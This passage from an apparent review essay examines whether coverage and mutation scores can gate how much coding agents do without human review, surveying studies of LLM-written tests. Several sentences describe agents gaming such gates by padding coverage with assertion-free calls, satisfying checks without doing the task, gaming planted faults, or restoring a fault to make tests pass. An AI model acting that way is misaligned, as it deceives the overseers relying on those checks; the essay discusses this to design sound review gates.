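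Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer, which corrects a mistake that only one of the three makes. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from about 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. One bad program accounts for much of this improvement. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 programs averaged about 173. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those inputs, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

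A single problem about circles and angles may not be typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that 12 models wrote in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, excluding programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and 71.8% did so on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the groups achieved only 24% of that gain. No combination of models did better than the strongest model alone.

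Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of the programs failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were laid out.

Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats all tests in a category as equally hard. Some of the excess could therefore come from inputs that are hard for every program, rather than from anything the models have in common. The difference matters to someone trying to make models more diverse, but not for a gate, because an error escapes when the agent and the check both fail on the same input, whatever the reason.

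It isn't clear how these results carry over to the strongest current models, which neither study includes. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, while Ghanem cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Both replications also compare programs with other programs. A type checker or a proof checker isn't trained on the same text as the agent, so it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots, but it can only catch the kinds of error it covers.

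### Four uses of one signal

People use a signal such as coverage to answer at least four different questions:

- Which of these test suites for our program is the best?
- Which of our codebases has the best checks?
- Which model writes the best tests?
- Is this codebase, at 80%, good enough for an agent to merge without review?

A study can find a strong correlation that helps with one of these questions and is useless or misleading for the others. Imagine two codebases with three test suites each. This table gives the share of faults that each suite detects, according to its coverage:

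| | 60% coverage | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase A | 50% | 60% | 70% | | |
| Codebase B | | | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Within each codebase, coverage ranks the suites perfectly, and ten more points of coverage always go with ten more points of fault detection. But coverage ranks the two codebases wrongly, because B has higher coverage and its tests catch fewer faults. This could happen if B's tests run a lot of code but seldom check the results. A rule that required 80% coverage would treat A's best suite and B's worst as equals, though A's detects 70% of faults and B's detects 20%.

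*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage could separate better from worse models moderately well, and for some measures strongly, when the models wrote tests from correct code, but the correlation was weak when they wrote tests from buggy code. A gate exists for cases where the code may be wrong, so the result for correct code is little evidence of how the signal would work there.

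Setting an absolute threshold is the most demanding use of a signal, because a team has to know the escape probability at each value of the signal and compare it with the cost of review. A correlation doesn't provide that probability, since it would stay the same if every suite in the table detected half as many faults. A ranking doesn't either, because some suite comes first even if all of them are poor. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of faults in code written by models, even the best test suites detected only about 30% of faults, after the models received inputs that trigger the faults and a description of the intended behavior. With the costs in the example above, the agent can go without review only if fewer than about 7% (50 ÷ 700) of its tasks end in an escaped error.

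The same difficulty arises inside a codebase. Files sit in packages and packages in modules, and a relationship that holds between modules may not hold between the files in one of them. Statisticians use the term "ecological inference" for reasoning from groups to their members. *Ecological inference in empirical software engineering* (Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu, 2011) raised the problem for software research, where the choice of level can affect a study's findings about software quality.

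### What a gate needs from a signal

A signal is fit to control an agent's autonomy if it predicts errors that escape the checks at the level where autonomy is decided, is independent of the agent, covers the failures that matter, and remains predictive when the agent tries to satisfy it.

The unit of decision is whatever the gate allows or blocks, usually a single change. In the worked example, escaped errors cost an average of 3.5 per easy task and 122.5 per hard task. A signal that could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones would let the team review only the hard half, bringing the average cost to about 27 per task. With a single score for the whole codebase, even a perfectly accurate one, the team's best option is to review every task at 50 each, which wastes almost half of that money.

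Independence requires that a given score mean the same thing when the agent is the one making the mistakes. The tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' study fail this requirement, because their coverage stayed almost the same while their fault detection fell by nearly half. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly found that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Using a model from another company to write the tests may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence because, as Ghanem warns, companies train their models on much of the same public code.

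Escaped errors also differ in cost. Suppose nine in ten cost 10 each and the tenth costs 6,910, which gives the average of 700 in the example. A check that caught all the low-cost errors would prevent 90% of escapes but only about 1% of the damage. Littlewood and colleagues similarly note that a method can be very good at finding faults that seldom cause failures and still do little to make a program more reliable. In security, a reputable tool can miss a whole class of costly errors. In *Broken by Default*, the widely used code analyser CodeQL caught none of 90 vulnerabilities that the mathematical tool had proved. A gate that required a clean CodeQL report would have let all 90 through, even though CodeQL shares none of the models' training.

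The last requirement is that the signal must still predict which errors escape the checks once an agent's autonomy depends on it. Among human developers, high coverage may go with good fault detection because people who test every part of a program also tend to check the results carefully. An agent told to reach 90% coverage can add calls that run code without checking the results, and some agents do satisfy checks without doing the task. Agents can also game the planted faults used to measure ρ, so Ghanem advises keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. A team can test a signal for this weakness before relying on it by asking the agent to raise the score and then planting new faults. If coverage rises from 70% to 90% and the tests still miss the same share of faults, the higher score is no reason to give the agent more autonomy.

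## Coverage and mutation score in human-written tests

Programmers used coverage to judge their tests long before coding agents existed, and researchers have argued for decades about how much it reveals about test quality. In 2014, two papers at the same conference compared coverage with mutation score, the share of mutants that tests kill. One concluded that the two aren't strongly correlated, and the other that coverage predicts mutation score well. Researchers later disagreed about whether mutation score predicts the detection of real faults. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared and whether they held the number of tests fixed.

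### Many test suites for one program

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random test suites from the tests each program's developers had written, in sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests. They drew 1,000 suites of each size for each program, or 31,000 in all. For each suite they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and a stricter kind that requires every combination of conditions in a decision, then compared coverage with two scores based on mutants.

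The raw score is the share of all the program's mutants that the suite kills. The normalised score is the same share, counting only mutants in code that the suite runs. Suppose suite A runs half of a program and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, B has the higher raw score (42% against 40%) because it runs more of the code, but A has the higher normalised score because it is more thorough in checking the code it runs.

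The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between statement coverage and each score, with suites of all sizes pooled. τ is 1 if the suite with higher coverage has the higher score in every pair of suites, 0.5 if it does in three-quarters of the pairs, and 0 if it does in half of the pairs.

| Program | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score | Mutants that the full test suite missed |
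|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 | 11% |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 | 0.4% |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 | 11% |

Coverage is bound to correlate somewhat with the raw mutation score, because a test can't kill a mutant in a line it never runs. Results are more mixed for the normalised score, which is the share of the mutants a suite reaches that it kills. In HSQLDB, a database, suites with higher coverage had lower normalised scores, because some tests ran a lot of code and killed few mutants in it. The HSQLDB figures are odd, though, because its full test suite ran only 27% of the statements but killed 99.6% of the mutants. This is possible only if nearly all the mutants were in the code that the tests ran.

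Larger suites tend to run more code and kill more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes also compared suites of the same size. This always lowered the correlation between coverage and mutation score. The correlation was generally moderate with the raw score (0.4 to 0.7 on the scale they used) and generally low with the normalised score (under 0.4), but it varied a lot between programs. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still a useful predictor. For Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, so coverage did not predict which suite of a given size killed more mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor target.

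All three kinds of coverage ranked the suites in nearly the same order, so requiring branch coverage instead of statement coverage in a gate may add little. Inozemtseva and Holmes also question an aviation standard that requires full coverage of a strict kind for the most critical software, but their data are weak evidence on that point because their suites rarely reached very high coverage.

The last column of the table shows the study's main weakness. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning they behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 in ones and stops when the counter equals 10, changing the rule to "10 or more" has no effect. A fair score leaves such mutants out, but finding them means inspecting each mutant that the tests missed by hand. Inozemtseva and Holmes instead assumed that every mutant the full test suite missed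 was equivalent. The full suite therefore scores 100% by definition, even for Apache POI, where it never ran a third of the statements. The study can rank parts of a test suite against each other, but it can't show whether the whole suite is good enough to base a gate on.

### One test suite for each of many projects

*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) compares projects with each other, because most developers have only one test suite and want to know whether it is good enough. The study started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which only 729 had tests. Many of those didn't build, had failing tests or took too long, which left 232 for the main comparison. Most were small, with a median of about 700 lines.

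Statement coverage had a τ of 0.82 with mutation score, higher than branch coverage (0.77) or path coverage (0.67), which counts the routes that tests take through the code. In about 91% of pairs of projects, the one with higher statement coverage also had the higher mutation score. For automatically generated tests, the τ for statement coverage was lower, at 0.54. Adding a project's size, complexity or test suite size to its statement coverage didn't improve Gopinath and colleagues' prediction of its mutation score.

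Gopinath and colleagues also report an R² of 0.94. They forced their fitted line through zero, on the reasonable ground that tests that run no code kill no mutants, so this R² measures variation from zero instead of from the average. It therefore doesn't mean, as most readers would assume, that coverage explains 94% of the differences between projects. Suppose three projects all have 80% coverage and their mutation scores are 60, 70 and 80%. Coverage explains none of the differences between them, but a line through zero predicts 70% for each and has an R² of 0.99. The τ of 0.82 is better evidence of how closely coverage and mutation score are related.

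Gopinath and colleagues offer a simple explanation for the strong correlation. If mutants are spread evenly and tests catch every mutant they reach, mutation score equals coverage. Real tests miss some of the mutants they reach, so a more realistic version is:

mutation score = *c* × *d*

Here *c* is the share of mutants that the tests reach, which is roughly coverage, and *d* is the share of those that they kill, which is Inozemtseva and Holmes's normalised score. Across hundreds of projects, *c* ranges from near 0 to near 1, so it accounts for most of the differences in mutation score. Among well-covered projects, *c* hardly varies and *d* matters more. Consistent with this, τ was only 0.46 among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage, so the project with higher coverage had the higher mutation score in about 73% of pairs. A coverage gate would usually set its threshold in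 this range, where coverage is least informative.

*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026), a study of JavaScript projects, gives an idea of how low *d* can be. It reports a median statement coverage of 86.7% in 249 projects, and a median mutation score of 36.5% in the only 51 of these for which it could get scores. The two medians are hard to compare because they come from different sets of projects. In the 51, the tests killed a median of 68.4% of the mutants they reached. Since 36.5 is about half of 68.4, the tests in those projects probably reached only about half of the mutants. The 68.4% is the more useful figure, and it means that in a typical project the tests missed almost a third of the small faults in code they ran.

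All these projects use snapshot tests, which save the program's output the first time they run and fail if it later changes, so nobody has to work out what the output should be. Snapshot tests alone still killed 52.2% of the mutants they reached, about the same as the projects' other tests (52.8%). Like the test that copied the wrong fare for 12-year-olds, a snapshot test can kill mutants while treating a wrong output as correct.

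### Mutation score and real faults

A mutation score is useful in a gate only if tests that kill mutants also catch real mistakes. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while faults that people plant by hand seem to be harder to detect than real ones. If so, a team that plants faults by hand may underestimate how well its tests catch real faults.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this on a larger scale. The researchers searched the histories of five Java programs for changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept the 357 faults that a test could reproduce and whose fix they could separate from other edits. For each fault they had the faulty program, the corrected program and at least one developer-written test that exposes the fault. This let them compare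 480 pairs of test suites, where one suite in each pair includes the test that exposes the fault and the other does not.

In 258 of the 480 pairs (54%), adding that test didn't increase statement coverage, even though the better suite caught a real fault that the other missed. In the bus-fare example, a test at age 12 wouldn't increase coverage either, since the tests at 8 and 40 already run every line. Mutation score rose more often, in 75% of all pairs and in 59% of those where coverage stayed the same.

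Just and colleagues call a fault "coupled" to a mutant if the tests that expose the fault also kill that mutant. For 73% of the faults, the test added to expose the fault killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. Better mutation tools could raise this share by about ten percentage points. For the remaining 17%, Just and colleagues found no obvious kind of mutant that would help. Most of these faults were wrong algorithms that developers fixed by rewriting or changing the method, and a tool that changes one operator at a time can't imitate such faults. An agent that misunderstands a task could easily make this kind of error.

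The link between a fault and its mutants is also weak. When coverage stayed the same, the test that exposed the fault killed only two more mutants on average. In a program with 10,000 mutants, that raises the mutation score by 0.02 percentage points. Just and colleagues avoided this problem by creating mutants only in the code that the fix changed. If a gate used one mutation score for a whole codebase, tests that catch a given fault would score almost the same as tests that miss it.

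They also used three tools to generate 35,141 more test suites. Mutation score correlated with fault detection, usually moderately or strongly, and the correlation was stronger than coverage's in four of the five programs. To control for coverage, they compared suites using only the mutants that both suites reached. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault still had significantly higher mutation scores.

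Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues hadn't controlled for the number of tests. They reused 231 of the 357 Java faults and added 68 from programs in C. For each fault they pooled tests written by developers with tests generated by tools, and drew thousands of random suites. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, these correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

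Papadakis and colleagues also used the same data to compare the top 10% of suites by mutation score at each size with randomly chosen suites of that size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. They found no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. They concluded that mutants are good guides for improving tests, even though mutation score correlates only weakly with fault detection.

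The study suggests that the correlation is weak because irrelevant mutants add noise to the score. For at least half of the faults, some mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like it.

Both studies created their mutants in the corrected program. A gate has to use the program as the agent left it, including any mistakes, and Papadakis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for a program that still contains faults.

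### Whether to hold the number of tests fixed

In both disputes, the correlation is strong until someone compares only suites of equal size, and then much of it disappears. Inozemtseva and Holmes, and later Papadakis and colleagues, took this to mean that the number of tests explained much of the correlation. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that comparing only suites of equal size is a mistake. The paper's eight authors include Gopinath, Holmes and Just, who come from both sides of the coverage dispute.

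A confounder influences two other things and so makes them look connected. If the number of tests were a confounder, adding tests would raise both coverage and fault detection, and coverage itself might contribute nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that the same data fit other explanations. For example, a developer who notices that nothing tests the refund code might write five tests for it, which raise coverage and catch more faults. The extra tests are how the developer raised coverage, so comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. If the correlation between coverage and fault detection falls when suite size is held constant, that fall can't show which explanation is right.

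Chen and colleagues also think the number of tests is a poor variable to hold fixed. Developers write tests for a new feature or a bug they've just found, rather than aiming for a set number. They can also put ten checks in one test or split them into ten tests without changing what the tests catch. Drawing tests at random is unrealistic too, because developers and test-generating tools choose new tests based on those they already have.

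Their statistical objection is more technical. In Papadakis and colleagues' design, a suite either detects a given fault or doesn't. If a pool contains *N* tests, *K* of which detect the fault, the chance that a random suite of *n* tests detects it is:

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool detect it. A random suite with a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. Since nearly every suite detects the fault, there are few failures for mutation score to predict. The highest possible correlation between a normally distributed score and a yes-or-no result is:

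*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) ÷ √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *z* is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its right. The maximum is about 0.8 when *p* is 0.5, and it falls as *p* moves towards 0 or 1. For the Closure fault, the maximum is 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.31 is more than half of that, although it looks weak on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Other faults are more extreme. In JFreeChart, 42% of the tests in the pool detect one fault, so every random suite of the sizes that Chen and colleagues list detected it too, and they recorded the correlation as zero. In the library Commons Lang, only one test in the pool detects a certain fault, and the correlation for that fault was between 0.57 and 0.70 among suites of the same size but only 0.39 when size varied. If the number of tests were a confounder, holding it fixed should weaken the correlation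 for every fault, but here the correlation was stronger.

This is a strong reply to Papadakis and colleagues, but the cap on correlations doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes in the same way. They measured the share of thousands of mutants that a suite killed, rather than a yes-or-no result, and they used a rank correlation. Their near-zero result for Joda Time therefore still needs an explanation. The other objections do apply to that result, especially that nobody builds a test suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random.

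This matters more for a gate when someone is trying to raise the score. If a team measures coverage in a codebase that people wrote for their own purposes, it doesn't matter whether coverage or the number of tests improves fault detection, because the two usually rise together. That may change once an agent has a coverage target, because it can raise coverage by adding calls that check nothing. The team then needs to know whether raising coverage improves detection, which neither kind of correlation shows.

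### Choosing tests by coverage, by mutants or at random

Chen and colleagues proposed a different experiment, in which the method of choosing tests determines how many are chosen. They used the same 231 Java faults and only developer-written tests. For each fault, a program went through the tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran code that the tests kept so far hadn't run. It stopped when no test could add coverage. The program did this 100 times for each fault and recorded at every step whether the tests kept so far detected the fault. Chen and colleagues then repeated the procedure with mutants, keeping a test only if it killed a new one, and compared both methods with random selections of the same number of tests.

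Choosing tests by coverage or by mutants beat choosing them at random. On average, coverage did at least as well as mutants until there was no new code left to cover. After that, mutants could still be used to find useful tests, and the best method overall was to choose by coverage first and then switch to mutants. These results are good evidence that the benefit of coverage doesn't come only from having more tests.

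In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues took full test suites that detected a fault and reduced them to smaller suites with the same coverage. The reduced suites were substantially less likely to detect the fault, but a coverage gate could not distinguish them from the full ones. When suites were reduced to preserve mutation score instead, most still detected the fault.

Running simulations like these for every fault is expensive, so Chen and colleagues propose a shortcut called probabilistic coupling. For a known fault and a given goal, such as running a particular line or killing a particular mutant, it is the chance that a test meeting the goal also detects the fault:

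coupling = P(the test detects the fault | the test meets the goal)

Suppose the bus company has corrected its fare function and has tests at ages 5, 8, 12 and 40. Only the test at 12 would have caught the original mistake. Three of the four tests run the line that returns the child fare, so the coupling between that line and the mistake is 1/3. Only the test at 12 kills the mutant that changes "12 or under" to "under 12", so the coupling between that mutant and the mistake is 1. Chen and colleagues take the highest value among the goals of each kind, which here is 1/3 for statement coverage and 1 for mutation. Taking the highest value ignores the many mutants unrelated to the fault, which Papadakis and colleagues blamed for the weak correlations.

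Across the 231 faults, the highest coupling was close to the probability that a suite meeting all the goals would detect the fault. One minus that coupling is therefore a rough estimate of how often such a suite would miss it. That estimate is more useful for a gate than a correlation is. A team could calculate it from its agents' known past mistakes, but it would be of little use for kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

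### What a coverage gate can use

Low coverage is good evidence that a gate should keep human review, because tests can't catch a fault in code they never run. In the earlier example, the agent errs on 20% of tasks, an escaped error costs 700 and a review costs 50. If review catches every error, skipping it is worthwhile only if the tests catch at least 64% of the agent's errors. If tests are the only other check, errors fall evenly across the code and the tests run only 60% of it, they can catch at most about 60% of the errors, however carefully they check the results. The team can therefore decide to keep review without measuring anything else.

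High coverage alone isn't enough to decide whether an agent needs review. If the tests run 90% of the code, they have to catch about 71% of the errors they reach before the agent can work without review. Fujita and colleagues measured a median of 68%, at which the agent would still need review. Gopinath and colleagues' fitted line corresponds to about 87%, at which it wouldn't. Both figures come from mutants, and tests may catch a smaller share of an agent's own errors.

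A gate should also measure coverage on the lines that the agent changed, not just on the whole codebase. Even 100% coverage of those lines can't reveal code that the agent should have written and didn't. If the agent omits the rule that some passengers travel free, the missing code doesn't lower the coverage.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest using coverage to find untested code, then using mutants to check the tests once coverage is high. They note that Google's mutation testing works similarly. Google chose this arrangement for practicality and efficiency, so its example shows only that a large company can run mutation testing. The evidence that the order works comes from the experiment on the 231 faults.

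The studies support mutation score as a better signal than coverage, but none of them gives a score above which an agent can safely work without review. Mutation score is also harder to obtain. The tool that Fujita and colleagues used can't handle all JavaScript code, and it needs every existing test to pass before it starts. They got a score for only 51 of the 249 projects in which they had measured coverage, so a rule that required a score could not have been applied to about four in five of those projects.

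## Coverage and mutation score in tests written by language models

People wrote most of the tests in those studies, and a developer writing a test usually has some idea of what the program should do. Coding agents now write many tests too, often for code they have just written. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that by February 2026, between 22 and 29% of about 128,000 active GitHub repositories showed traces of coding agents. If a gate uses coverage to set how much an agent may do alone, an agent that writes tests also produces the coverage figure the gate uses.

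To catch a fault, a test has to run the faulty code, make it behave differently from a correct program, and compare the result with the right expected value. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* calls a fault "triggered" when the behavior differs and "detected" only when the oracle also flags the difference. In the bus-fare example, a correct program would return 5 for age 12, so a test at that age that expects 10 triggers the fault but doesn't detect it. Coverage is useful to a gate only if tests that run more code also tend to detect more faults.

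### Choosing a model and judging a change

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen checked this for tests written by models in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They used 318 faulty methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, a public collection of real faults in open-source Java projects that includes each method before and after its fix. Eleven models wrote the tests, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite for each version of every method, which produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests. The prompt contained the method and some surrounding code, but no separate description of what the method should do. A suite detected the fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one.

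The table covers tests the models wrote from the fixed code. Each data point pairs one setting's average coverage or mutation score over the methods with the share of faults its tests detected. The numbers are Pearson correlations (*r*), where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. For the last two columns, Zhao and colleagues kept a fixed number of tests per method.

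| Measure | All tests | 3 tests per method | 10 tests per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Condition coverage | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Models whose tests covered more branches or killed more mutants also caught more real faults. Holding the number of tests fixed changed this relationship less than it did in the studies of human-written tests. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a model writes about as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas the earlier researchers drew tests at random from a large pool.

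Within a single model, however, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was typically below 0.2. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 methods at random from one model's output, averaged their coverage and fault detection, and repeated this 1,000 times. Averages of random samples correlate about as strongly as individual items do, so the correlation between one method's coverage and whether its tests catch its fault is roughly the same. An *r* of 0.2 means that coverage accounts for 4% of the variation in detection. Mutation score also correlated only weakly with detection within every model.

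Both results can be true because all the models wrote tests for the same 318 methods. Faults that are hard to catch lowered every model's score, so the differences between models mostly reflected how well each one writes tests. A model that writes better tests probably both explores more branches and chooses better expected values. Within one model, some faults are much harder to catch than others, and coverage doesn't distinguish these from the easier ones. A team could therefore use branch coverage to choose which model writes its tests, but coverage gives very little help in deciding which of that model's changes can skip review.

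Even the comparison between models is less certain than a correlation of 0.86 makes it look. With 13 data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage and from 0.10 to 0.87 for statement coverage. These intervals overlap so much that the study is weak evidence for preferring branch coverage. When Zhao and colleagues calculated a single percentage from the branches of all the methods combined, as coverage tools commonly do for a codebase, the branch coverage correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.54, since a few long methods can dominate the total.

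The study used only Java, one way of prompting and models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw the developers' own Defects4J tests in training, but the generated tests changed substantially depending on which version of a method the model was given, so the models weren't simply reproducing memorized tests.

### Tests written from faulty code

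When the models wrote tests from the faulty versions, the correlation between coverage and detection was weak both within and across models. One of the examples shows why. The Java method StringUtils.equals compares two pieces of text. Java can store text as a String, which never changes, or as a StringBuilder, which a program can edit, and the method should return true whenever the characters match. The faulty version relied on String's own comparison, which returns false if the other text isn't also a String. The same model, with the same prompt, wrote these two checks:

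```
// from the fixed code
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// from the faulty code
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Both of the model's inputs were good. The second check triggers the fault, since a correct program would return true, but the model wrote the program's incorrect output as the expected result. The test therefore passes and adds to coverage, but it will fail as soon as someone fixes the method.

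Mutation testing doesn't solve this problem. A mutation tool starts only when every test passes, so someone would first have to remove any test that exposes the bug. The tool would then score the remaining tests on how well they detect changes to the buggy program. The second check above would raise the score by killing any mutant that correctly returned true for these inputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't calculate mutation scores for faulty code.

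When an agent tests its own new code, any mistake in that code means it is writing tests from incorrect code, so results for tests written from correct code are little help in judging its current change. They are more relevant to later changes, because if the code is correct, tests that describe its behavior can catch a later change that breaks it.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often models write tests that pass only when a fault is present. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in and around the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. They then gave a model the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and had it write tests for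 the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

Tools that generate tests can make this worse, because they commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept some failing tests to count the ones that revealed a fault. An ordinary tool would have discarded them all and kept the tests whose assertions match the faulty behavior.

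After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who fixes the fault will see a test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. An agent told to make every test pass could put the fault back. The planted faults were small edits to correct code, so the percentages may differ for faults that come from an agent's own misunderstandings, but it's hard to see why a model would be better at noticing those.

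A team could leave the agent's new tests out of the coverage figure. Tests that existed before the change can't contain mistakes copied from it, although some may check behavior that the change was supposed to alter. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipongkor and colleagues in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java and 27% in Python. In the earlier cost example, tests had to catch at least 64% of an agent's errors before it could skip review. If errors are spread evenly over the added lines, existing tests would miss that threshold in both languages, even if they caught every error in the lines they ran.

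### When nearly every suite has full coverage

Coverage also has a problem when the code is correct, because tests written by models can execute nearly all of a small program. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. They measured coverage and mutation score for the suites that ran successfully. Median line and branch coverage were both 100% for all 40 combinations of configuration and prompt. Mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage (0.11) and branch coverage (0.10).

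Line coverage is little help in comparing test suites when almost all of them get the top score. With one of the prompts, the tests by GPT-5.2 with reasoning had an average line coverage of 99.95%. Their average mutation score was 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so a suite that killed 81% of the mutants and one that killed 99% would both have been unremarkable, and both would have passed a gate that required 90% coverage. As in Gopinath and colleagues' well-covered projects, the share of mutants that the tests reach hardly varies, so nearly all the differences in mutation score come from the share of reached mutants that the tests kill.

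Mutation score has more room to improve than coverage, though not much. Its average was between 84 and 96% in every combination, and some of the surviving mutants may be equivalent to the original program. One prompt explicitly asked for tests that fail if anyone changes an operator, a constant or a condition. It had the highest average for seven of the ten configurations, but for most configurations the best and worst prompts were less than four points apart. Writing more tests didn't seem to help, as suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores (*r* = −0.31).

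Many of the 4,000 suites have no score because they crashed, failed to import the class or ran out of time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning produced between 72 and 84 usable suites out of 100, depending on the prompt. One DeepSeek configuration produced only seven, and their average mutation score of 96.2% was the highest in the study. Most of Claude's failures occurred because the class name was capitalized incorrectly in the prompt and the model copied the mistake, which an agent could fix after running the tests once. The human-written suites killed 88.3% of mutants, but on a different set of 82 classes, so Al-Ahmad and colleagues warn against concluding that the models tested better than people.

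### Tests in agents' pull requests

Coverage is much lower in real projects. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that didn't, from the same 391 Java repositories. They could build and run the tests for 95 of those repositories. In the pull requests to these 95 that changed both tests and production code, the tests ran an estimated 51.3% of the new production lines when an agent took part and 48.1% when none did, a difference that could easily be chance. Coverage of the changed lines therefore varies enough to identify changes that the tests barely run.

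Across all repositories combined, pull requests with and without agents changed tests about equally often, at 60.1% and 59.4%. But agents did more of their work in repositories where people seldom change tests. In a typical repository, and for changes of the same size, an estimated 55.0% of pull requests with an agent change tests, compared with 45.8% of those without. A company that compared its agents with its developers across all its projects could blame the agents for the testing habits of the teams that use them.

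Agents also do a different mix of testing work. Per 100 comparable pull requests, those involving an agent included about 7 to 10 more that added a test, 5 to 8 fewer that changed an existing test, and 1 to 4 fewer that deleted one. Adding tests can raise coverage, but old tests may keep passing without checking what the program is now supposed to do. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behavior.

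Agents show little sign of padding their coverage with tests that check nothing. Of the tests they added, 6.4% had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% in pull requests without an agent. Part of this gap may come from developers putting checks in shared helper functions, where the count missed them. The study also doesn't show what agents would do if their autonomy depended on coverage. A check counts even if its expected value is wrong, so the faulty StringUtils test would have counted as a test with a check.

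The clearest weakness was in pull requests that changed only tests. Tests in those from agents covered an estimated 44.5% of the lines in the classes they exercised, compared with 55.6% for tests in those made without agents. Only 11 repositories had both kinds, so this difference could change with more data. Milanese and colleagues didn't measure whether the tests detect faults. They also included only merged pull requests, which leaves out any that reviewers rejected, perhaps for bad tests.

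### Tests from someone who didn't write the code

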